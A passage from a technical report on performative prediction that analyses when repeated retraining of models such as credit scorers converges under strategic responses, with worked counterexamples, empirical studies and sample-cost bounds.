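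The counterexample for full retraining works the same way and closely resembles the earlier example from Izzo and colleagues. The parameter θ again lies between −1 and 1, the loss is βyθ, and the outcome y is always εθ. Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however small ε is, unless it starts from the stable model at 0. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² to the loss supplies the missing curvature. With β = 1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 1, retraining from θ = 1 then gives −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, converging to 0. Perdomo and colleagues added a penalty of this kind in their credit simulations to make the loss strongly convex. In general, a penalty also changes which model is stable.

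Small gradient steps would again have converged, even without a penalty. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore needed a different counterexample for RGD, in which the response reinforces each change in the model. Their loss is −βzθ and the data are always z = 1 + εθ, so a larger θ raises z, and a larger z makes the loss fall faster as θ increases. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the stable model is −10. Starting from 0 with steps of size 0.5, RGD goes to 0.5, 1.025 and 1.576, and its distance from the stable model grows by 5% each time. Smaller steps slow this growth, but every step of positive size still moves RGD further from the stable model.

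If the loss isn't smooth, a small change in the data can change the gradient abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues use a loss with a kink, C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², and again let y = εθ. With ε = 0.25, γ = 1, C = 10 and a starting model of θ = 2, y is 0.5. Because C is large, the best fit makes the first term as low as possible, which requires θ ≤ −2. The second term is smallest for the value closest to 1, so retraining gives θ = −2. Now y is −0.5, the first term is lowest for θ ≥ 2, and retraining returns to θ = 2. The sequence keeps alternating between 2 and −2 and never reaches the stable model at about 0.29.

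The limit on sensitivity matters even when the loss is as simple as (y − θ)². Let the outcome always be 1 + εθ, so that full retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. The ratio ρ equals ε here. Starting from 0:

- With ε = 0.5 the models are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and they converge to 2.
- With ε = 1 they are 1, 2, 3 and so on. No stable model exists, because no θ equals 1 + θ.
- With ε = 2 they are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. There is a stable model at −1, but every round doubles the distance from it.

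Gradient steps have the same threshold. When the loss in the RGD counterexample has curvature γ, each step multiplies the distance from the stable model by 1 − η(γ − εβ), so the distance grows whenever ε is above γ/β. At exactly γ/β there is again no stable model. The threshold is therefore sharp for both procedures, meaning that no higher one could guarantee convergence for all problems.

A stable model can exist under weaker conditions than those that make retraining converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one exists if the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, the set of allowed models is closed and bounded, and the sensitivity is finite. If responses jump as the model changes, there may be no stable model. Suppose that the model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and that the outcome is 0 when θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise. With squared loss, the best fit equals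 the outcome, which never matches the θ that produced it, so no model is stable and full retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

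## What does the method assume about how people respond?

The convergence results for REGD depend on how people behave, though a bank that runs it doesn't need to know why its applicants behave that way. The first five assumptions below come from describing the whole response with one distribution map that the learner can sample, and the sixth comes from the limit on sensitivity.

1. The response depends only on the current model. This excludes people whose past reactions still matter. An applicant who paid off a loan to satisfy last year's model has less debt this year too, whichever model the bank now uses.
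2. People have finished responding before the bank collects data. This excludes slow adjustment. In the published-estimate example, a learner that replaced 10 with 15 and sampled before anyone reacted would again find a mean of 15. The new estimate would look stable, although people's responses would later raise the mean to 17.5.
3. The same model always produces the same distribution. This excludes recessions, and also changes in how loan officers or teachers act on the same scores.
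4. Only one organisation's model causes the shift. If applicants also respond to a rival bank's model, the first bank's data can change while its own model stays the same.
5. The learner observes the true outcome for everyone in its sample. This excludes a lender that turns people down, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. Each new model also changes who those people are.
6. Similar parameters produce similar data. This excludes responses in which a slight change to the model shifts the data a long way.

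Later work relaxes some of these, for instance by allowing populations that remember and several model owners.

A real retraining loop can break several of these assumptions at once. From 2012 to 2023, the state of Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated how likely each middle school student was to graduate from high school on time. The state trained new models every year, but it could use only students whose graduation outcomes it already knew (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*). It trained its 8th-grade model for 2020–21 on students who had been in 8th grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The newest of these data were five years old, so they reflected no response to the models of the previous few years. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports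 that the state also gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. If schools changed their practice, the same model could lead to different outcomes, and the state would have had trouble finding out why.

### Where similar models produce similar data

The sixth assumption holds in the credit simulations of Perdomo and colleagues, where applicants have linear utility and quadratic costs and shift their features from x to x − εθ. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the model's weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.8. Applicants then lower those features by 0.3 and 0.4. If the bank raises the second weight to 0.9, they lower the second feature by 0.45 instead of 0.4. Each applicant's features end up 0.05 away from where they would have been under the old model, which is ε times the 0.1 change in the weights.

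Moving every applicant by ε‖θ − θ′‖ in this way turns D(θ) into D(θ′), so the distribution map is ε-sensitive regardless of the population's distribution before it responded. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives this response as the canonical example of ε-sensitivity.

Applicants are assumed to value every further improvement in the score equally, but to find each further change to their features harder than the last. As a result, applicants with excellent scores change their features exactly as much as applicants with terrible ones. This is a reasonable approximation if the interest rate falls steadily with the predicted risk, but a poor one if the bank only approves or rejects, since an applicant far above the cutoff then has no reason to change anything.

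### When people care only about a cutoff

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) study people who know the classifier exactly and care only about passing. Such a person either moves exactly to the cutoff, like the parents who bought just enough books to get a child into school, or doesn't move at all.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a bank accepts anyone with at least 5. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score costs 1 per point. Everyone between 4 and 5 then moves to 5, which puts a tenth of the population exactly at the cutoff and leaves nobody just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that if people who weigh benefit against cost in this way respond at all, their scores can't have a continuous distribution, and there is always an empty region below the cutoff. Giving people different costs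 changes who moves, but it doesn't prevent this because everyone who moves still goes exactly to the cutoff.

The distribution map can be continuous even when the distributions it produces have spikes. If the bank raises the cutoff from 5 to 5.1, most of the people at the cutoff raise their scores by another 0.1. Those who started between 4 and 4.1, 1% of the population, give up and keep their original scores. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions is only 0.019, or 0.19 per unit of change in the cutoff. For this population, the sensitivity condition holds with ε = 0.2, even though every individual response is all-or-nothing.

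The condition fails if too many people change their behavior at nearly the same cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, where moving from x to x′ costs |x² − x′²|. At a cutoff of 1, everyone is willing to do what it takes to pass, since even someone at 0 faces a cost of only 1. At 1.01, everyone below about 0.14 gives up, which is 14% of the population. At 1.0001, 1.4% give up, so making the change in the cutoff a hundred times smaller makes the share who give up only ten times smaller. The shift per unit of change therefore grows without limit as the change gets smaller, and no finite ε can bound it. This happens because score changes near 0 cost almost nothing, so people with quite different low scores face almost the same total cost.

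An actual jump requires many people to cross the cutoff together. This happens if a large group has identical recorded features, or if the model makes a single prediction for everyone, as in the earlier example where the outcome flips when θ passes ½.

Cutoffs cause another problem if the bank also measures its loss by the share of wrong decisions. Suppose the chance of repaying rises with the original score and passes ½ at some score, which is the best cutoff if nobody responds. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that a stable cutoff exists if everyone responds or if nobody does, but not if a randomly chosen fraction never respond and the rest do. Just below any cutoff above that score, the only people left are those who never respond. Most of them would repay, so a lower cutoff would produce fewer wrong decisions on the current data. Once the bank lowers it, people less likely to repay move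 up to the new cutoff, and a higher one would then produce fewer wrong decisions. Full retraining goes back and forth between two cutoffs forever. In a simulation with 100,000 people, it oscillated substantially even when only 1% of them never responded.

This can happen even when ε is finite. It doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the share of wrong decisions is neither a smooth nor a strongly convex function of the cutoff. Repeated gradient descent isn't well defined for this function, since its derivative doesn't always exist. If a bank instead trains its model on a smooth, strongly convex loss and applies a cutoff afterwards, the theorem still covers the training as long as ε is small enough.

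### Do real scores bunch at cutoffs?

If people responded to cutoffs with perfect knowledge, we would expect spikes in real data. Jagadeesan and colleagues collected several cases without such spikes. In a 2003 dataset of FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, the distribution looks continuous, although lenders commonly required a score of at least 620 for prime-rate loans. This is fairly weak evidence, because lenders may have used different cutoffs and other information. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but researchers found no significant jump at the rounding points.

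New York's high school exit exams are an exception. Until 2012, the distribution of scores jumped at the pass marks because teachers who graded the exams raised students' scores to just above them. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed the grading. The teachers knew the pass mark and controlled the score directly, whereas students can't aim for an exact mark.

In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested what happens when people do know the rule. They built an app that imitated a digital lender and paid participants if it classified them as high earners. Participants who saw the rule's coefficients tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who didn't see them often failed to change their behaviour in the right direction.

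Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which each person responds to a version of the classifier with a random error of standard deviation s in each parameter. People then aim at different cutoffs, which spreads out the spike and fills in the gap. At most a fraction ‖θ − θ′‖/(2s) of the population has to change to turn D(θ) into D(θ′). With s = 0.5, for example, two cutoffs 0.1 apart produce distributions that differ in at most 10% of people. If features have a limited range, this gives a finite ε for any cost function, though the bound is loose when people see the classifier almost exactly.

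### Evidence from schools, search and hospitals

People also respond to models by changing how they treat others, and critics see stronger evidence of jumps in these responses. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", citing field studies in education, online search and medicine.

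The education study evaluated DEWS, a system that gave each student an estimated probability of graduating on time, with a margin of error that was nearly always about 0.03. DEWS labeled a student high risk if the estimate plus the margin was below 0.785, low risk if the estimate minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The state advised schools to look at high-risk students first. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. These people are alike in most respects, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably an effect of the label.

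Among 1,888 students near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Among 2,746 students near the boundary between low and moderate risk, the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the study can't rule out that there is no jump at either cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites the study as having shown a jump, which is a stronger claim than these intervals support.

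*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures how strongly the order of search results affects clicks. Its 85 participants installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. Swapping the top two results cut the original top result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and swapping the first and third cut it by more than half. *Performative Power* (2022) reports a similar effect for search advertisements, where showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second adds 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of about 21%.

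These effects are large, but the experiment changed the order of results directly and didn't measure how often a small change to Google's ranking model would change that order. The design also assumed that rearranging one page doesn't affect what a user does on later searches, which is a version of the no-memory assumption. The researchers kept the changes small for this reason. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

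The medical study found the clearest jump. Doctors classify newborns under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and US guidelines recommend intensive care for all of them. Chyn, Gold and Hastings (2019), in *The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children*, compared 2,726 children born in Rhode Island at 1,300 to 1,700 grams. They left out births within three grams of the cutoff, where rounded measurements pile up. Children just under the cutoff later scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on school tests and were 17.1 percentage points more likely to enrol in college. By age 14, the government had spent $66,997 less on them through social programmes. However, this cutoff applies to birth weight, not to the output of a retrained model.

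### How far the evidence counts against the method

D(θ) can be continuous even when decision-makers act on a cutoff. A label may change one student's prospects abruptly, but a slightly different model changes the labels of only a few students. Farina and Perdomo's argument that a cutoff always makes D(θ) discontinuous is therefore too general.

Suppose a new model raised every Wisconsin student's estimated probability by 0.01. About half of the students near each boundary would move to a lower risk category. If the point estimates are right, about 75 fewer students would graduate on time, out of roughly 215,000 in the data. A change half as large would have about half the effect, so outcomes would shift gradually even if the label affected each student abruptly.

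DEWS fits the condition poorly for a different reason. Its models combined methods such as random forests and gradient-boosted decision trees, which split students into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. These trees have no fixed list of weights that a gradient step could adjust, so the distance ‖θ − θ′‖ has no obvious meaning for them.

The bank can run the method without a theory of human motives, which is a real advantage and the main defence of the method. To know that the procedure will converge, however, the bank needs an upper limit on ε. It could derive one from assumptions such as quadratic costs, but then it is relying on a theory of behaviour. Comparing past deployments gives only a lower limit. If two cutoffs 0.1 apart produce data 0.019 apart, ε is at least 0.19, but two models that the bank has never deployed might give a higher ratio.

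The defence therefore supports the procedure better than the guarantee, but the critics haven't shown that the continuity condition is false in these settings. None of the three studies made small changes to a learned model and measured how far the whole population's data moved, which is the quantity that ε limits. The search experiment suggests that a strong response may be as much of an obstacle as an abrupt one, because a continuous response can still have an ε too large for the classical guarantees. Farina and Perdomo's algorithms need no limit on ε, but they produce a stable mixture of models instead of a single one.

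## How conservative is the convergence condition?

Retraining can converge on some problems even when ρ is above the limit of 1. Simulations give some idea of how far above 1 ρ can be with retraining still converging, and simple calculations show why this happens.

### The credit-scoring simulations

Perdomo and colleagues built their credit simulator on a public dataset from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. They selected 18,357 borrowers so that those who had defaulted (45%) and those who hadn't were roughly balanced. Each borrower has 10 features, scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Simulated applicants can manipulate three of them: how much of their credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they have. The other features, such as age, stay fixed.

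The bank uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default. The bank also adds a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to the loss. The penalty is (γ/2)‖θ‖², with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. It supplies all of the guaranteed curvature, because the logistic loss for a single applicant is flat in most directions.

After each deployment, applicants shift their three features from x to x − εθ. The researchers treated the resulting 18,357 records as the whole population, so they tested RRM and RGD without the sampling noise of REGD. They tried ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1000, and both procedures converged for small values and diverged for large ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran RRM to convergence at ε = 100 to find the stable model, so 100 is small enough for RRM. They also reported β = 4.72 for the original data, which puts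 γ/β, the limit below which convergence is guaranteed, at about 0.011.

| ε | ρ, using β from the original data | Shift in a feature with weight 0.1 | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.001 standard deviations | Converged |
| 1 | 87 | 0.1 standard deviations | Converged |
| 100 | 8,700 | 10 standard deviations | Converged |
| 1000 | 87,000 | 100 standard deviations | Diverged |

RRM therefore converged at almost 9,000 times the limit for guaranteed convergence. One reason for the gap is that ρ combines the least curvature anywhere with the fastest change in the gradient anywhere, although the two need not occur together.

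For RGD, none of the four values of ε met the original 2020 condition, which requires ε to be below about 0.003 at the step size used. The later condition of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues covers ε = 0.01, but only with much smaller steps. At the step size in their theorem, which is below 0.0002 here, the guaranteed progress is so slow that halving the distance to the stable model could take more than a million deployments. The experiments used steps of about 0.4, and the plot of the RGD runs covers roughly 3,000 rounds.

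Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also ran the simulator at ε = 100, updating the model on one applicant at a time. Their step-size formula fails there because γ − εβ is negative, so they removed ε from it and chose a multiplier by trial and error. Lazy deploy, which makes many updates between deployments, did much better than greedy deploy, which is REGD with a sample of one. The result at ε = 100 is therefore better evidence for full retraining and close approximations to it than for REGD.

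### What an assumed response leaves out

Perdomo and colleagues call their setting "semi-synthetic" because the borrowers are real but a formula determines their response. The simulator, part of the WhyNot software library, keeps every applicant's outcome fixed. In the version used for the paper, applicants also return to their original features before responding to each new model. The simulator therefore satisfies by construction most of the assumptions a real bank would worry about. It can show that ρ < 1 isn't necessary for convergence under this response, but it can't show how large ε is for real borrowers or whether they respond this way.

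The larger values of ε aren't realistic either. At ε = 100, a weight of just 0.1 on the number of open credit lines would lead every applicant to reduce that number by ten standard deviations, leaving most of them with a negative number, so this run is best seen as a stress test of the algorithm. However, the guaranteed limit is also very low. At ε = 0.011, even a weight of 1 moves a feature by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the theorem covers only responses that the bank would hardly notice.

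The assumed response may also be unusually easy to cope with, because every applicant moves by the same amount and the differences between applicants stay the same. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025) point out in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* that in regression, a learner can remove such a shift by centring the data. The earth mover's distance still counts the shift in full. If some applicants could manipulate their features much more easily than others, retraining might fail at a lower ε.

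### The size of a response and its direction

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move, but not in which direction. Some responses push the data away from the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of forecasting travel time on a road. If the forecast is shorter than usual, more drivers choose the road and the trip takes longer. Other responses reinforce the prediction, as when a video platform more prominently displays videos it expects people to watch for a long time.

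The difference matters a lot for gradient steps. The following example, calculated for this report, uses the published-estimate problem with a different response. The loss is again ½(z − θ)², but the data now have mean 10 − 1.5θ, so raising the estimate by 1 lowers the true average by 1.5. The stable estimate is 4, because 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. The sensitivity is 1.5, so with β = γ = 1, ρ is also 1.5, well above the limit.

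| Deployment | RRM estimate | Mean of resulting data | RGD estimate (η = 0.2) | Mean of resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 10 | −5 |
| 1 | −5 | 17.5 | 7 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | −16.25 | 5.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | −16.25 | 34.38 | 4.75 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 34.38 | −41.56 | 4.38 | 3.44 |

Full retraining jumps past the stable estimate each time and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Gradient steps of size 0.2 halve the distance each round. With REGD, if each sample average has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate ends up fluctuating around the stable estimate of 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

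If the data have mean 10 + bθ, each gradient step with step size η multiplies the distance from the stable estimate by 1 − η(1 − b). With b = −1.5 this factor is 1 − 2.5η, so gradient descent converges for every step size below 0.8, and a step size of 0.4 reaches the stable estimate, 4, in one step. With small enough steps, it converges for every b below 1, including b = −100. The classical condition requires b to lie between −1 and 1, so it excludes cases where people respond strongly in the direction opposite to the prediction.

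The convergence proof for RGD loses this information when it bounds the effect of the response. It assumes that the response works directly against the curvature, which gives a lower bound of γ − εβ on the strength of the gradient's pull towards the stable model. In the example, this bound is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is negative and so doesn't guarantee convergence. The response actually adds to the curvature in this case, so the true strength is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

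When the response reinforces the prediction, the worst case occurs. Suppose the mean is 10 + 1.5θ, so ε and ρ are again 1.5. The stable estimate is now −20. Starting from 10, full retraining gives 25, 47.5 and 81.25, moving further from it each time. Gradient steps also move away from −20 at every step size, as in the earlier counterexample for RGD.

A learner can sometimes tell the two cases apart by watching how successive models change. Smaller steps may help if the models jump back and forth with growing swings, but they won't produce convergence if the models keep moving in the same direction by growing amounts. Perdomo and colleagues saw the back-and-forth pattern when they ran RRM at a large ε in a simpler, two-feature version of their credit simulation. With many parameters, though, the response may oppose the model in some directions and reinforce it in others.

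### Adding a penalty to meet the condition

Since ρ = εβ/γ, we can offset a strong response by adding a penalty to the loss, which raises γ. In the example with mean 10 + 1.5θ, we add θ²/2. The best fit to data with mean m is then m/2 instead of m, so full retraining replaces θ with 5 + 0.75θ. Starting from θ = 10, the estimates are 12.5, 14.38, 15.78 and so on, converging to 20.

Convergence comes with a large prediction error. When the learner publishes an estimate of 20, the true average becomes 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40, so the estimate is off by 20. The error was only 15 at the initial estimate of 10, and it would be 10 if the learner always published 0 and zero at the original stable estimate of −20. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't solve the problem. With a penalty of λθ²/2, full retraining converges only if λ is above 0.5, and it then converges to 10/(λ − 0.5).

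| Penalty weight λ | Final estimate | True average after deployment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

In the example, every penalty that makes retraining converge replaces the equilibrium at −20 with one where the prediction has an error of more than 10. As λ grows, the estimate approaches 0. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularisation "can be destructive" and may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. They also prove that finding a stable model can be computationally hard when ρ is above 1.

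Perdomo and colleagues recommend regularisation for a different problem, in which the loss is smooth and convex but lacks the curvature that retraining needs. They assume that ε is below 1 and that no two allowed models are more than 1 apart. They add a penalty of (a/2)‖θ − θ_0‖², with a = β√ε/(1 − ε), to keep the model near its starting point θ_0. Full retraining then converges to a model whose performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε).

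This choice of a balances two errors. A larger penalty brings the stable and optimal models for the penalised loss closer together, but makes that loss a worse substitute for the original one. When the response is weak, a small penalty is enough to control both errors. For ε = 0.01, √ε/(1 − ε) is about 0.1. For ε = 0.81 it is about 4.7, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 1.

The argument covers only ε below 1 because the penalty raises the smoothness constant as well as the curvature. The guarantee then requires ε to be below a/(a + β), which is less than 1 however large a is. In the example with ε = 1.5, RRM is still guaranteed to converge, because the penalty doesn't affect the half of the smoothness condition that its proof uses. The relevant ratio therefore falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The penalty extends the convergence guarantee to strong responses, but not the guarantee of low performative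 risk.

In the credit simulation, this remedy would guarantee convergence but leave the bank with a nearly useless model. Perdomo and colleagues put the data-dependent part of the smoothness constant at 2, so bringing the ratio below 1 at ε = 100 would take a penalty with γ above 200, instead of 0.054. With a penalty that large, no manipulable feature in the stable model could have a weight above 0.01. A change of one standard deviation in such a feature would then alter the predicted probability of default by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The bank didn't need the guarantee, because full retraining converged at ε = 100 with the original penalty.

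### When a penalty is worth its price

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) makes the best case for using regularisation against strong responses. Hardt cites the experiment on search rankings to argue that in real settings a model's influence on the data is often too large to treat as a small correction. The analysis assumes that the average outcome for an item is the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and b times the model's prediction. On a video platform, the outcome might be the time people spend watching a video, and the stable signal might be the video's quality.

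Hardt proves that for any positive b, full retraining with a large enough penalty converges to a positive multiple of the stable signal. Suppose two videos have signals of 10 and 20 minutes, b is 1.5 and λ is 1. Retraining ends up predicting 20 and 40 minutes, while people watch for 40 and 80. The predictions are half the true watch times, but they put the videos in the right order. The stable model without a penalty predicts −20 and −40 minutes, which is impossible and reverses the order. A platform that only needs a ranking would therefore benefit from the penalty, but a bank that sets interest rates from predicted default risks needs accurate predictions.

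Even the ranking can be wrong if the response varies between items. Hardt's formula for this case divides each item's signal by its own value of 1 + λ − b. With λ = 1, a video with a signal of 10 and b = 1.5 gets a prediction of 20, while a video with a signal of 12 and b = 0.5 gets a prediction of 8. The worse video ranks first because its audience responds more strongly to the platform's predictions.

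Hardt shows that a learner can recover b from two rounds of retraining when b is the same for all items. In the earlier example with λ = 1, the estimates were 10, 12.5 and 14.38. The second change is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying this ratio by 1 + λ gives b = 1.5. The learner can then calculate the original stable estimate of −20 and deploy it directly. This assumes that the learner sees the whole distribution and that the response is linear and doesn't change over time. With finite samples, noise in two small changes could make their ratio quite inaccurate.

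Cyffers and colleagues chose the penalty for a different goal, which was a final model that predicts well on the data as they were before any deployment. They studied linear regression where the response adds a multiple of each feature's weight to that feature's effect on the outcome. To a first approximation, the best penalty is proportional to the average strength of the response on the features that really predict the outcome. It is positive when the response reinforces those features and negative, rewarding large weights, when the response weakens them. Some excess loss usually remains because a single penalty can't correct responses that differ between features.

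In the published-estimate problem with mean 10 + 0.5θ, a penalty weight of 0.5 makes retraining converge to 10, the average before anyone responded. Once the learner publishes 10, however, the true average becomes 15. Without the penalty, retraining would have converged to 20, which equals the true average once published, so the penalty does harm when judged by performative risk. Cyffers and colleagues prefer to judge a learner against the original data because that standard doesn't reward it for steering people's responses.

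## What does it cost in samples, computation and deployments?

A bank that runs REGD needs samples (people whose outcomes it observes), computer time, and deployments. Deployments are usually the scarcest, because each one takes engineering work and the bank then has to wait for people to adjust. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a large social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

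Computation rarely limits retraining. A gradient step on a sample needs one gradient per person, whereas full retraining usually passes over the same sample many times. The comparison below is therefore mostly between the number of people sampled and the number of deployments. The target accuracy δ is a distance in parameters from the stable model, except where it is stated to be a gap in loss.

### The sample bound of 2020

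For their guarantee on REGD, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the sample in round t contains a number of people on the order of

log(t/p)/(εδ)^m

where p is the permitted chance of failure and m is the dimension of a data point. The credit data have ten features and one outcome, so m is 11. If εδ is 0.1, then (1/0.1)¹¹ is 10¹¹. Constants and the logarithm aside, the bank would need a hundred billion fresh applicants in every round, about twelve times the number of people alive.

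The exponent arises because the proof requires the whole sample to be within εδ of D(θ_t) in earth mover's distance. Suppose the data are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. For the sample to be close to the data, almost every point in the cube must have a sampled person nearby. Otherwise, some of the probability mass has to move too far. If the cube is divided into cells with sides of 0.1, there are 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two and 10¹¹ in eleven, and the sample needs roughly one person per cell.

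The bound grows as people's response to the model weakens, even though at ε = 0 the problem is ordinary supervised learning. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10³³. This happens because the sampling error the proof permits shrinks with ε. For full retraining, the same argument would work with a sampling error of up to δ(γ/β − ε), which doesn't vanish when ε does. The bound would then no longer grow as the response weakens, but it would still have the exponent m.

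The bound comes from one proof technique and shows that this many people are enough, but REGD may need fewer. REGD uses its sample only to estimate an average gradient, which is much easier than reproducing a whole distribution. If no person's gradient is longer than 1, the average of 100 gradients is typically within 0.1 of the true average, whatever m is.

### One person per deployment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used this fact to remove the exponential bound. They assume that the average squared length of the gradient is at most σ² + L²r², where r is the distance from the current parameters to the best fit on the current data. Their greedy deploy is REGD with a sample of one. If ρ is below 1 and the step size in round k is

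η_k = 1/((γ − εβ)k + 8L²/(γ − εβ))

then after k updates the expected squared distance from the stable model is at most

M/((γ − εβ)²k + 8L²)

Here M is the larger of 2σ² and the product of 8L² and the squared starting distance. Getting within δ therefore takes on the order of 1/δ² people. The dimension m doesn't appear, although σ² can grow with the number of parameters. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on fixed data has the same rate, with γ in place of γ − εβ.

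In the published-estimate example with ε = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, the learner starts at 10 and the stable estimate is 20. The theorem guarantees a typical (root-mean-square) distance of 0.1 from the stable estimate after about 320,000 updates. An exact calculation for this example shows that about 11,000 updates are enough. Since every update is also a deployment, even 11,000 updates would take about 30 years at one deployment a day.

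### Waiting longer between deployments

After deployment k, lazy deploy takes n₀k^α gradient steps, each using data from a new person, before deploying the updated model. The learner chooses n₀ and α. When lazy deploy takes many steps between deployments, it closely approximates full retraining.

For ρ below 1, the expected squared distance eventually falls at a rate close to 1/k^α. Reaching δ then takes on the order of (1/δ)^(2/α) deployments and (1/δ)^(2+2/α) people. For δ = 0.01, leaving out constants and small corrections to the exponents, the bounds are:

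| Method | Deployments | People |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deploy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy deploy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy deploy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy deploy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

A large α reduces both the number of deployments and the number of people needed, and the number of people approaches what greedy deploy needs. Judging by these bounds, α = 1 has no advantage over greedy deploy, but upper bounds can't show which method is better on a given problem.

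Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore compared the methods on the published-estimate problem, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 10, over 30 repetitions. Greedy deploy did better when the response was weak, and lazy deploy with α = 1 did better when it was strong. Their theory suggests this pattern because the progress of each greedy step depends on γ − εβ, which approaches zero near the threshold, whereas lazy deploy's steps between deployments use fixed data and so depend on the full curvature γ.

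Further experiments used α = 0.5, 1 and 2 with ε = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Short waits between deployments led to faster progress early on, but long waits worked better in the end. Over 50,000 updates, the three values of α give about 1,800, 316 and 53 deployments, compared with 50,000 for greedy deploy.

The starting point complicates the comparison between greedy and lazy deploy. Every run started at 10, a value chosen to limit the effect of a bad start. But the stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), so the starting distance is 2.5 for ε = 0.2 and 90 for ε = 0.9. Greedy deploy recovers slowly from a distant start. With the step sizes from the theorem and L = 1, its estimate for ε = 0.9 is still about 1.4 from the stable one after 50,000 updates, and sampling noise accounts for less than 0.01 of that. Much of lazy deploy's advantage under strong responses may therefore come from recovering faster from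 a distant start.

In the credit simulator, greedy deploy again performed better at ε = 0.001, well inside the range where the theory guarantees convergence.

### Few deployments without many more people

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao showed that the slow recovery from a distant start is avoidable. Because the gradient bias that the response causes shrinks near the stable model, standard results for fixed data carry over with small changes. With suitable step sizes and ρ below 1, stochastic gradient descent gets within δ of the stable model using a number of people on the order of

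[(ρ/(1 − ρ))² + κ/(1 − ρ)] log(d₀²/δ²) + σ²/((1 − ρ)²γ²δ²)

where d₀ is the starting distance, σ² is now the variance of the gradient, and κ is the smoothness of the average loss in the parameters divided by γ. The starting distance appears only inside a logarithm. The final term is the cost of averaging out noise, and it is the usual cost for fixed data multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ)². That factor is 4 for ρ = 0.5 and 100 for ρ = 0.9.

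The logarithmic term matters for REGD even when samples are huge, because it counts the gradient steps needed without any noise. In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' proof for RGD, the corresponding factor is 4(1 + ε²)β²/(γ − εβ)². On the credit data β/γ is about 87, so at ρ = 0.5 this older factor is about 121,000. If κ is also 87, the newer factor is about 175, ignoring constants. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao also analysed an accelerated method, which adds momentum from earlier steps and replaces κ with its square root. Their proof requires ρ below roughly κ^(−1/4), or about 0.33 here, though in their simulations acceleration helped far beyond the classical threshold.

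All of the above assumes one person per deployment. To reduce the number of deployments, a stochastic method can run on fixed data between them, long enough each time to approximate full retraining more and more closely. The number of deployments is then on the order of log(1/δ)/(1 − ρ). The number of people still grows as 1/δ², but it is larger by a factor of about log(1/(1 − ρ))/(1 − ρ), which is 23 for ρ = 0.9.

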